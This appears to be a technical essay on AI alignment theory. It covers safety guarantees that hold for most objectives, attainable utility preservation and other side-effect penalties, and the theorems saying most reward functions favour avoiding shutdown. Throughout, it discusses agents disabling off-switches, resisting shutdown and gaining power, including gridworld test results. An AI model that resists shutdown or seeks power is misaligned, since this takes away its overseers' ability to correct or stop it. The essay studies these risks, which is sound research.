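# Safety guarantees that hold for most objectives but miss the ones humans care about

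## What it means for a guarantee to hold for most objectives

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Much of its theory concerns objectives (what an agent is trying to achieve) in general, because nobody can write down everything people care about or know in advance exactly what objective a trained system will end up with. Researchers may therefore prove that a method is safe on average over all possible objectives, or that most objectives would lead a capable system into some dangerous behaviour. Such a result can be true without settling what happens for the objectives people care about, since people do not pick their objectives at random. Whether it applies to them depends on how "most" is defined and whether human objectives are in that majority.

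### An agent, its objective and what it can attain

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its theorems with a world of eight states. An agent starts in a state we can call the hallway. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can enter a room on the left or the right, which it cannot then leave. Each room has an entrance and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the near corner, but if it steps into the far one it has to step straight back.

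A reward function gives a number to each state, and the agent tries to make the total over time large. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Later rewards count for less, so at a discount rate of 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. Suppose the reward is 1 in the far corner of the right-hand room and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the near corner of that room walks to the far corner and stays there, for a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. If the reward is instead in the far corner of the left-hand room, an agent in the near corner of that room can collect it only every other step, for a total of about 4.7. An agent in the off state gets no reward under either objective.

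Each of these totals is an attainable utility, the most value an agent could get for a given objective from a given starting state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the term for what textbooks call optimal value. Regret is the value an agent loses by following one policy instead of the best one for the true objective. An agent that sits in the near right-hand corner when the true objective rewards the far one has a regret of 9.

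### The forms of a general claim

Write L(R) for the loss that some method causes when the true objective is R; regret is one such loss. To speak of "most" objectives or of an "average" one, a theorist usually needs a distribution over objectives, which assigns them probabilities. A general claim of safety can then take at least five forms:

- For every objective: L(R) is at most t for every R in a stated set. This is a worst-case guarantee.
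- On average: the mean of L(R) over the distribution is at most ε.
- With high probability: L(R) is at most t, except for a share δ of the distribution.
- For most members of each orbit: among all the reshufflings of any one reward function, at least as many favour the claim as oppose it.
- Outside a set of measure zero: L(R) is at most t with probability one. The objectives left over, the exceptional set, have probability zero, which does not mean that there are none.

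Only the worst-case form supports a definite conclusion about one fixed objective, and only if that objective belongs to the stated set. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an example: if one option leaves open everything that another does and more, no objective can make the wider option worth less than the narrower one. Such claims rarely apply, however. Tarsney concedes that in most real choices, each action forecloses something that another would have kept open.

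An average is often much easier to establish, but it can hide extreme cases. In the eight-state world, suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The formulas of Turner and colleagues then give the future an average value per step of 0.67 from a right-hand corner, 0.59 from the near left-hand corner and 0.5 from the off state. But an agent whose objective rewards only being off does best by switching itself off, whatever the average. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008), a survey of how hard computing problems are on typical inputs, describes an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of n binary digits except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is 400 steps on about a million inputs and about a million steps on the remaining one. The average is only 401 steps, even though one input takes about a million. The average is also sensitive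 to the scale of measurement. If a different machine needs the square of the number of steps, the average rises to about 1.2 million, and that single input accounts for most of it. An average loss is similarly sensitive when the loss is measured on an arbitrary scale.

A high-probability claim limits how many exceptions there are, but not how bad they can be. Bogdanov and Trevisan think it absurd to call an algorithm efficient on average if it is slow on 30% of inputs, even though its median running time looks fine. They prefer a definition by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which requires longer running times to be increasingly rare. Applied to objectives, this definition would require catastrophic losses to be much rarer than small ones. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't specify which objectives are the rare ones.

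An orbit is the set of all reward functions we can make from one reward function by reshuffling which state gets which reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives eight states the rewards 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, where the 3 belongs to the off state. Those numbers can be arranged in 1,680 different ways, so the orbit has that many members. The agent with the original rewards switches itself off. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s in the right-hand room, the agent goes right instead. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, as they do about avoiding shutdown, they mean that in every orbit it holds for at least as many members as the opposite does. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split would satisfy it.

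Counting within each orbit avoids having to say how likely each orbit is, but it gives no verdict when orbits disagree. An example from Tarsney shows how easily this happens. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 11/12 from the other option. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects only 1/9 from ruling out an outcome and 1/4 from raising the chance of the one it values. These results are the same whichever outcome is the exception, so every agent in the first orbit prefers ruling out and every agent in the second prefers raising. Which option a "random" agent prefers therefore depends on whether random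 agents are mostly easy to please, like the first, or hard to please, like the second, and we can't settle that from ignorance about their goals.

Counting reward functions within an orbit also doesn't show whether the result holds for a given one. Thorstad calls such claims "motivationally inert" because an agent maximises its own values, not reshuffled versions of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, otherwise treats these theorems as strong evidence, but it too interprets them as describing tendencies across the space of goals rather than facts about a fixed agent.

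Guarantees that fail only on a set of measure zero have a more basic problem. A continuous distribution gives every single objective probability zero, so a claim that holds with probability one can still fail for any particular objective we name. For instance, the strongest result in Tarsney's paper holds with probability one for a random agent, but it does not cover an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is easy to describe, but the paper's definition of a random agent gives it probability zero.

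### From the assumed distribution to the one we face

How much a general claim is worth for the objectives that people actually use is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that losses are never negative and that their average over the assumed distribution is at most ε. Then at most a share ε/t of objectives can have a loss above t, because a larger share would push the average over ε by itself. (This is Markov's inequality.)

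Now let p(R) be the probability of an objective under the assumed distribution and q(R) its probability under the distribution we face. The density ratio q(R)/p(R) tells us how many times more likely the objective is in practice than in the theorem. If this ratio is never more than M, then

average loss we face = Σ q(R) L(R) = Σ [q(R)/p(R)] p(R) L(R) ≤ M Σ p(R) L(R) ≤ Mε.

If one of 10,000 equally likely objectives has loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, the average loss is only 0.0001. How much protection that gives us depends on how designers choose the objective.

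| How designers choose | M | Bound Mε | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among all 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Evenly among 100 that include the bad one | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Evenly among 100 that leave it out | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Always the bad one | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same M but different outcomes. The ratio limits how large the loss can be, and to know more we have to know which objectives people choose.

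Statisticians use the same ratio when they train a predictor on one population and apply it to another. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) treat a uniform bound on the ratio as one way to limit the difference between populations, where a bound of 1 means no difference, but they consider this condition stringent. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) drops it because even normal distributions can violate it. For two bell curves with equal widths and different centres, the ratio grows without limit in one tail. A weaker condition bounds only the average of the squared ratio, by some number V². For losses between 0 and 1, this gives a ceiling of V√ε. With the 100 objectives above, V is 10 and the ceiling is 0.1, ten times the earlier one, but a finite V can exist even when no finite M does.

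For one fixed objective and a continuous distribution, neither version helps. The objective has probability zero under p and one under q, so no finite M exists, and an average loss of a billionth is compatible with any loss on that objective. Assuming that similar objectives have similar losses does not solve this, because the similar objectives can also be a tiny share of the total. In the eight-state world, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the objectives within 0.1 of a given one in every state make up at most 0.2⁸ of the total, or about 2.6 in a million. With a hundred states, the share is around 10⁻⁷⁰. A method could fail completely on all of these objectives and barely change the average.

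A bound on average loss can also amount to a worst-case guarantee, provided that the distribution gives every objective we care about enough weight compared with ε. For example, with 10,000 equally likely objectives, an average loss of 0.00001 would mean that no single objective has a loss above 0.1.

### Why human objectives are not a random sample

If the assumed distribution draws a separate random reward for each state, the density ratio for human goals is probably enormous. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of what such draws miss. Participants invented single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and the researchers translated each of the 98 games into a small program that computes a score. The five most common building blocks of these programs accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, though half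 of the 126 distinct building blocks appeared only once. People threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. These were playful goals in a single room, so the percentages probably mean little outside it. But the goals look very different from rewards drawn independently for each state, which might assign 0.8 to a ball in the bin and 0.1 to the same ball a centimetre to the left.

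*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), a review of how human thinking about cause and effect suits human life, describes people's goals as compositional, coarse-grained, dependent on context and liable to change. A coarse-grained goal gives many states exactly the same reward. Someone who wants a tidy room, for example, is indifferent between a vast number of tidy rooms. When the rewards of states are drawn independently from continuous distributions, such exact ties have probability zero. An ordinary human goal can therefore be an exception to a theorem that holds with probability one.

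Human goals also overlap. Breaking a vase, in an example from *Conservative Agency*, interferes with every objective that involves vases, so a method that protects one such objective tends to protect the others. Failures cluster for the same reason. Suppose that the 100 objectives designers choose among all need the vase intact, that the other 9,900 do not, and that the method breaks it, causing a loss of 1 on each objective that needs it. The average loss over all 10,000 objectives is 0.01, but the average loss people experience is 1 because designers choose only from those 100.

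Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem counts all members of an orbit equally, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that harmless members may still be hard to find. How well selection works depends on designers and training methods, which a count of reward functions does not measure.

### Claims of danger

Anyone who rejects a safety guarantee because human goals are not random has to raise the same objection to results that sound alarming. In the reversed example, 9,999 of the 10,000 objectives would make a machine resist shutdown. If designers choose at random, with equal odds, among 100 objectives that include the exception, the machine resists in 99 cases out of 100, but if they can find the exception and choose it, the machine never resists.

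Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would favour robbery, but that doesn't mean this person might easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, yet the person is not much more likely to commit one. This seems right as a criticism of counting alone. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent system would reliably learn better values than these, but that depends on how machines acquire their values, which also can't be established by counting. Tarsney, who defends a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals, explicitly acknowledges having given no argument that the goals of real AI systems are anything close to random.

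A claim of danger has less to establish than a claim of safety. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, whereas a 50% chance of safety would reassure nobody. In the reversed example, the probability of danger stays at least 50% for any density ratio up to 5,000. In the original example, the guarantee that the average loss will stay within 1% no longer holds once the ratio exceeds 100.

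## Avoiding side effects by preserving the ability to pursue random goals

A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may break furniture that stands on the shortest path, and no designer can list everything the robot should leave alone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner et al.) proposes a method that doesn't need such a list, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent has to do its task while keeping its ability to pursue a set of other objectives roughly unchanged. These objectives can be random, so the designer doesn't need to know what people value.

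### How the penalty works

The designer writes a main reward function R, which may be incomplete, and supplies n auxiliary objectives, which are not part of the task. For each auxiliary objective i, Q_i(s, a) is the most value the agent could get for i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only i. One of the available actions, the no-op, is to do nothing for one step. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent this reward for each action:

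R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

For each auxiliary objective, the agent compares what it could attain after acting with what it could attain after waiting. The penalty is the average size of these changes, multiplied by a number λ that the designer chooses. Doing nothing carries no penalty. (The 2019 version divides the total change by the total attainable utility after a no-op, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.)

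Suppose a robot can go through a vase or around it, and has two auxiliary objectives. One depends on the vase, and the other only requires the robot to be near the window. Going through the vase changes the attainable utility of the vase objective from 9 to 0 and that of the window objective from 8 to 8.5, an average change of 4.75. Going around changes them to 8.8 and 8.1, an average change of 0.15. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.475 and 0.015. If the shortcut is worth an extra 0.2 in main reward, the robot goes around.

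The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every objective.

An agent's impact can also be measured against baselines other than doing nothing, but each creates its own problem. An agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalized when a clock's hands move, so it has a reason to stop the clock. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But this only works if doing nothing is harmless, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative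 Side Effects* (2021) points out that it isn't always. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing could cause a crash.

Finally, somebody has to choose λ. If it is too high the agent does nothing, and if it is too low the penalty has no effect. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. As Naiff and Goel point out, this assumes that there is a safe and useful range in between and that people would notice on leaving it. (There is also a calibrated form of AUP, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).)

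### What is hoped and what is proved

AUP is based on the hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different objectives will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if it knows nothing about which one that is. Turner and colleagues did not prove this. They proved that under standard assumptions the learning algorithm converges with probability one, which means that the agent's estimates eventually settle down. This doesn't rule out side effects, because the estimates could also settle down for an agent that learns to break the vase.

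A more relevant result from the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues applies when an agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, taking at most k steps each way. For every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states then differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. This is because whatever the agent could attain from one state, it can also attain from the other after a delay of at most k steps. With k = 5 and γ = 0.996, the difference is at most 4.96 out of a possible 250, or about 2%.

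This is a worst-case guarantee, so it covers human objectives along with all the others. An action the agent can quickly undo does little damage to its ability to pursue any objective, so AUP barely penalises it. But the bound gives no reassurance about actions the agent can't undo, which are the ones that worry people.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, came closer to a justification. They consider an agent that doesn't know the true objective, which a person will reveal at some later time. Until then, its best policy balances two things: the average reward it collects along the way and the average attainable utility of the state it has reached when the person speaks. If there is a fixed chance p of this happening at each step, the agent should act as if each state s had the reward

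(1 − p) × average of R(s) + p × average of V_R(s),

where V_R(s) is the attainable utility of s for objective R, and it should multiply its discount rate by 1 − p.

This shows that an agent in such a position should keep its options open. However, both averages are taken over a distribution that describes what the true objective might be. An agent that averages over random objectives instead is solving a different problem, unless its designers really know that little about the true objective. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over possible true objectives is hard to specify, and that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution. AUP also conflicts with the theorem because it penalises gains in attainable utility, which the theorem favours.

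### Random goals in small worlds

So the case for AUP rests mostly on experiments. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a score hidden from it dropped by 2 if it caused a particular side effect. By default, each trial used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. They compared AUP with a plain agent, a version of AUP that penalised only losses, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

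| Behaviour to avoid | Plain agent | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling an off-switch | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

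The version that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A simpler version without a model disabled the off-switch. It compared acting with waiting for a single step. An agent pursuing an auxiliary objective would usually disable the switch after that step anyway, so acting and waiting looked almost the same.

In the crate world, five random objectives were enough for AUP to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that attainable utilities in that world rise and fall together across objectives, since otherwise they would have had to draw an enormous number to find one that protected the crate. But they also expect that relative reachability would have passed every test if it had used the same step-by-step comparison and the same penalty on gains, so AUP's better results here are probably due to those design choices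 rather than to random goals.

In the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues returned to the crate and the person. They let each agent act for ten steps, then revealed an objective that neither agent had seen and measured how well the agent could do from there. Out of 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat the plain agent on 780 in the crate world but on only 493 in the world with the person. The researchers then tried an objective that a designer might actually have, with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. AUP's advantage was 472 with the crate and 495 with the person. A loss of 2 at every step adds up to 500 at their discount rate of 0.996, so AUP avoided nearly all of the damage.

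They were unsure why the results with the person looked so different, and note that they had designed AUP to pass these two tests. Still, in the world with the person, AUP was no better than a coin flip for random objectives and almost perfect for the one that mattered. The difference is in our favour here, but it means that the share of random objectives a method serves can be a very poor guide to how well it serves a particular one.

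### One random reward in a larger world

SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained agents to build grey patterns or remove red ones, and measured how much they disturbed green patterns that their reward function ignored. They compared AUP, using a single auxiliary objective, with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

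| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | about the same | about 75% |

These results are good on two tasks and weaker on the others. They also vary a lot between runs. Another batch on the first task with the same settings gave 98% of the reward and just over half of the side effects. A cruder penalty, which measured how far the cells had moved from their starting arrangement, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but led to lower reward. In the world with random yellow cells, it usually left the agent with no reward. All of the agents in this comparison were tested on the same levels they trained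 on.

The auxiliary objective was also not random in the same sense as before. An agent could never learn to pursue an objective that rewards each of billions of states independently. The researchers instead let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They didn't choose this number to protect green cells, but it reflects whatever varied most in that world. Using a random weighting of the pixels instead worked well with the yellow cells but reduced side effects only slightly in the other three tasks. The experiment therefore shows that an uninformed designer can sometimes get a useful auxiliary objective from the environment, but it provides little evidence about objectives drawn evenly from all possible ones.

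Adding more auxiliary objectives didn't help either, although it had in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues found that performance was poor with more than two, and they did not know why.

### Averaging over future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. For example, someone who asks an agent to carry a box across the room may later want flowers in the vase, so the agent should not break it. The method assumes that a second task will begin in whatever state the first one ends. The second task is to reach a particular goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

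A task that would take the agent N steps has a value of γᴺ, or zero if the agent can't complete it. The agent receives an extra reward in proportion to the average of these values. Unlike a reward based only on being able to return to the start, this one distinguishes between irreversible actions. A cook who breaks eggs to make an omelette can never return to the starting state, so a rule that rewards only that ability would not penalize the cook further for setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task reward would still fall, because a fire rules out many tasks that broken eggs do not.

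But the simple version creates a bad incentive. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the agent gains by taking it away, because eating it would make every future task involving the sushi impossible. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs N steps to reach a goal and the reference agent would need N′, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger of the two. With a discount rate of 0.9 and N′ = 4, an agent that needs six steps gets 0.53, while one that needs two gets 0.66, the same as if it needed four. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, tasks that need the sushi are worth nothing to the real agent, even if it took the sushi away in time.

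It follows that in a deterministic world, no policy can earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing does, because the larger of N and N′ is never below N′. This holds regardless of how likely each future task is. It guarantees against meddling, but doesn't ensure that an agent with a task to do will spare what people value.

In tests, the exact version of the method caused no side effects in worlds with a vase, a box, and a puzzle with two movable boxes, where a plain agent caused one, one and two per episode, respectively. It also did not interfere with the sushi. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximation that could handle three boxes averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for the plain agent.

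The reference agent also handles some delayed effects that AUP misses. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so comparing each action with doing nothing at that step gives the robot no reason to close it. The robot does have a reason if the comparison is with never having acted, because then the vase would have stayed intact. But the same comparison can lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues think the task reward should deal with this, for instance by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact.

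### Why random goals work better in small worlds

In a small world, most goals need the same few states, which helps random goals detect side effects. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue anything, and in a room with one crate, a large share of all possible situations depend on being able to move it. Suppose a patient agent can reach any of N states and stay there, and an objective gives each state an independent, uniformly random reward between 0 and 1. The agent will choose the best state, whose average reward is N/(N + 1), or 0.952 with 20 states. If the agent traps a crate and loses access to half the states, this average falls to 0.909. Half of all random objectives lose their best state, so a sample of five will include at least one of them 97% of the time.

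With a million states, losing half of them reduces the best achievable reward, averaged over random objectives, by only about a millionth. Half of these objectives lose their highest-reward state, but one of the remaining states is almost always nearly as good. Human objectives are often harder to satisfy, and a person who needs one of the lost states may have no substitute.

The same problem appears if each objective concerns only one thing, so that nothing else can replace it. Imagine a world with 1,000 independent features, such as a vase, a fence and a heap of gravel. Each feature has its own auxiliary objective, which gives a reward of 1 at every step while that feature is intact, and all 1,000 objectives have equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, each objective has an attainable utility of 100. People care about only one feature.

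If the agent destroys the one feature people value, one attainable utility falls from 100 to 0 and the other 999 stay the same. The average change is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1λ. Ordinary work that ruins 20 features nobody cares about incurs a penalty of 2λ, 20 times as large. Any λ low enough to permit that work will therefore also permit the agent to destroy the valued feature. People's objective is 1,000 times as likely in practice as under equal weights, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, the objective's entire value. If the designer picks only 30 of the objectives at random, there is a 97% chance that people's objective isn't among them, and then destroying the valued feature incurs no penalty.

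The future-task method would behave differently in this world because its goals are complete states. If every feature is either intact or destroyed, permanently destroying one rules out half of all possible goals. Ignoring travel time, the first such loss halves the extra reward, which is a strong deterrent. But each further loss halves what remains, so an agent whose task requires many irreversible changes would soon have little extra reward left to lose. After ten losses, destroying the valued feature would reduce the extra reward by only about 0.05% of the original amount.

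These examples assume that the features are independent, but real ones often aren't. A house fire would ruin hundreds of them at once. Equal weights are therefore most likely to fail for valuable things that little else depends on, such as the only copy of someone's photographs. They can also fail when something trivial to us is physically enormous. Naiff and Goel's review describes an AI whose actions slightly shift the Earth and, over a billion years, change the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be a much smaller effect. They conclude that a measure of impact has to depend on what people care about.

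### Whose abilities the penalty protects

Even well-chosen auxiliary objectives leave another gap, because Q_i measures only what the *agent* could attain. This hardly matters in a gridworld, where only the agent can act and people get what they want by giving it new instructions. Elsewhere, an agent can keep all of its own options while taking away other people's. For example, if it takes the only key to a workshop, it can still get in but others can't. More generally, a penalty on the agent's own abilities can miss power held by other systems.

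One reply is that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If very capable systems cause catastrophes mainly by acquiring power, then an agent that doesn't acquire any should leave people about as able to pursue their goals as they would be without it. That assumption is plausible for some dangers, but an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory could let one escape and cause a pandemic without becoming any more powerful.

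A later proposal takes the concern with power further by making the agent's own main reward the only auxiliary objective. With other auxiliary objectives, a very capable agent might find a plan that greatly increased how much of its own reward it could attain but left its attainable utility for the auxiliary objectives unchanged. No such plan exists when the main and auxiliary objectives are the same. The final version penalises only gains, so the agent can use up an opportunity for reward without a penalty.

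This loses the benefit of using random objectives, since a robot that only has to cross rooms can break every vase in the house and still cross rooms just as well. Critics also argued that the reward and the penalty would now directly oppose each other, so that depending on λ the agent would either do nothing useful or simply pursue its reward. In defence of the idea, a factory manager can be told to make plenty of paperclips this month but not to expand the factory. That instruction seems clear in general, but it doesn't settle whether the manager may repair a broken machine. It is also unclear what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it.

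The evidence for this version was thin. It came from a single gridworld with an off-switch, where the agent disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less, while the simple version with random objectives disabled it for any λ up to 1. Using the agent's own reward is also expected to do badly in SafeLife, even in the argument for it. It is meant to stop a superintelligent system from gaining power, on the theory that a system still under human control would have its own reasons not to break vases. So the proposal replaces AUP's protection against side effects with protection against the system gaining power, and someone who wants both would need another method to prevent side effects.

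*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) directly addresses the gap by counting what other agents could achieve. When the acting agent finishes, it receives its own reward plus a bonus for the state it leaves behind. The bonus is the average value of that state to others, over a distribution of what they might want and be able to do, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that the designer sets.

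They tested the idea in a simulated workshop with one key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time, and each needed the key to make a box. With a caring coefficient near zero, the first agent left with the key, and the agents scored −24 and −123. Once the coefficient exceeded 1/90, the first agent returned the key on its way out, and the scores became −25 and −33. It gave up one point to save the other agent 90. When the coefficient exceeded 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, so the first agent lost more points instead and the total didn't improve.

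An agent that gets credit for the average value to other agents can still make one of them worse off. In another example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent has to decide where to leave it. If it uses the average, it moves the doll closer to most of them and further from one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives. The agent can get credit only for the least favourable value function with nonzero probability, in which case it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. Or it can lose credit for making someone worse off but gain none for making them better off, in which case it leaves the doll where it was.

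In the world with 1,000 features, the least-favourable rule would protect the valued feature even if the designer thought it very unlikely that anyone cared about it. Non-obstruction is a related idea, which judges an AI by whether it leaves people worse off for any of a range of goals they might have. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining the value functions through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but say that they have not tried to solve the problem of obtaining a realistic set. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so a person whose losses are numerically small can still count for little.

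## The theorems that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for becoming better able to pursue random objectives. The penalty is useful only if agents would otherwise tend to gain such abilities. Turner and colleagues tried to prove in 2021 that they would. According to their theorems, in many environments it is optimal for most reward functions to keep options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. Thorstad treats these theorems as a leading formal argument for expecting AI systems to seek dangerous amounts of power.

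### Power as average attainable utility

One common philosophical definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues make this precise by averaging attainable utility over a distribution of objectives. For a state s and discount rate γ,

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is the attainable utility of s for objective R. They subtract R(s), the reward for being in s right now, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

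The average values per step given earlier for the eight-state world, such as 0.67 for a right-hand corner, are powers in this sense.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If the only possible objective rewards being off, the off state has a power of 1 and both rooms have a power of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a sense in which the right-hand room gives more power whatever distribution we start with.

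### Why swapping rewards favours the larger set of options

The proof compares sets of options, where an option is a record of how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later steps counting for less. At γ = 0.9, an agent in the near left-hand corner can either stay there for 10 discounted steps or alternate between the two corners, spending about 5.3 steps in the near one and 4.7 in the far one. An agent in a right-hand corner can do both in its own room, and can also move to the other corner and stay there.

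If we pair each left-hand corner with a right-hand one and swap their labels, the two left-hand options become two of the three right-hand options. When swapping states in pairs fits one set of options inside another, the second set *contains a copy* of the first.

Take any reward function that makes the left-hand corner worth more than the right-hand one, and swap the rewards of the paired corners. Then

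right after the swap ≥ left before the swap > right before the swap ≥ left after the swap.

The first step holds because the right-hand room contains a copy of every option in the left-hand room. The middle step is our assumption. The last step holds because, after the swap, the left-hand room offers only part of what the right-hand room offered before. Together, these steps show that the swap reverses the preference.

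Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so a single swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours the right, and those favouring the left can never be a majority.

A reward function that favours the right room, though, can lack a partner that favours the left. Suppose the reward is 1 in the far corner of each room and 0 everywhere else. The right room is then worth more, because the agent can stay in the far corner only there. Swapping the rooms' rewards leaves this reward function unchanged, so the swap doesn't produce one that favours the left.

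Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. At any discount rate, going right from the hallway is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as going left. If designers drew every state's reward independently from the same distribution, reshuffling rewards among states would leave the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so going right would be at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

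Majorities of this kind don't always combine. The members of an orbit that give the off state less power than the left-hand room may not be the ones that give the left-hand room less power than the right-hand one, so two claims that each hold for half of an orbit might never both hold for the same member.

### Shutdown as one final state among many

Few realistic environments contain exact copies at every discount rate. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues instead consider an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. If the agent can settle permanently in several states, including shutdown, then in every orbit, settling somewhere other than shutdown is optimal for at least as many reward functions as shutting down.

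The same is true of any other single state. Most reward functions don't make a robot settle in the exact centre of a room, although it may well pass through. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so if its reward function favours ending up elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown entirely. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings available.

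A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent can settle in any of k states or shut down, all the rewards are different, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Across all reshufflings of the rewards, each of the k + 1 states gets the highest reward equally often, so shutdown is best for exactly 1/(k + 1) of the orbit. With k = 9, shutdown is best in 362,880 of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements, or 10%.

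A designer who gives shutdown the highest reward always chooses a reward function in that 10%. With nine other states, avoiding shutdown stays at least 50% likely for any density ratio up to 5. With 999,999 other states, the same holds for ratios up to 500,000. Adding states makes a randomly drawn reward function less likely to favour shutdown, but it doesn't make such a function harder for a designer to write.

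An agent that shuts itself down immediately is useless. A designer who wants the agent to settle in a particular working state gives that state the highest reward, which puts the reward function among the 90% that favour avoiding shutdown. That 90% therefore includes ordinary useful objectives as well as dangerous ones.

Ties also matter because human goals are often coarse-grained. If an objective gives the same top reward to five of the ten states, shutdown is among the best choices in half of the arrangements, but another state is always just as good. These ties count neither for nor against shutdown in the theorem, which doesn't cover how the agent would break them.

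### Stronger fractions and weaker agents

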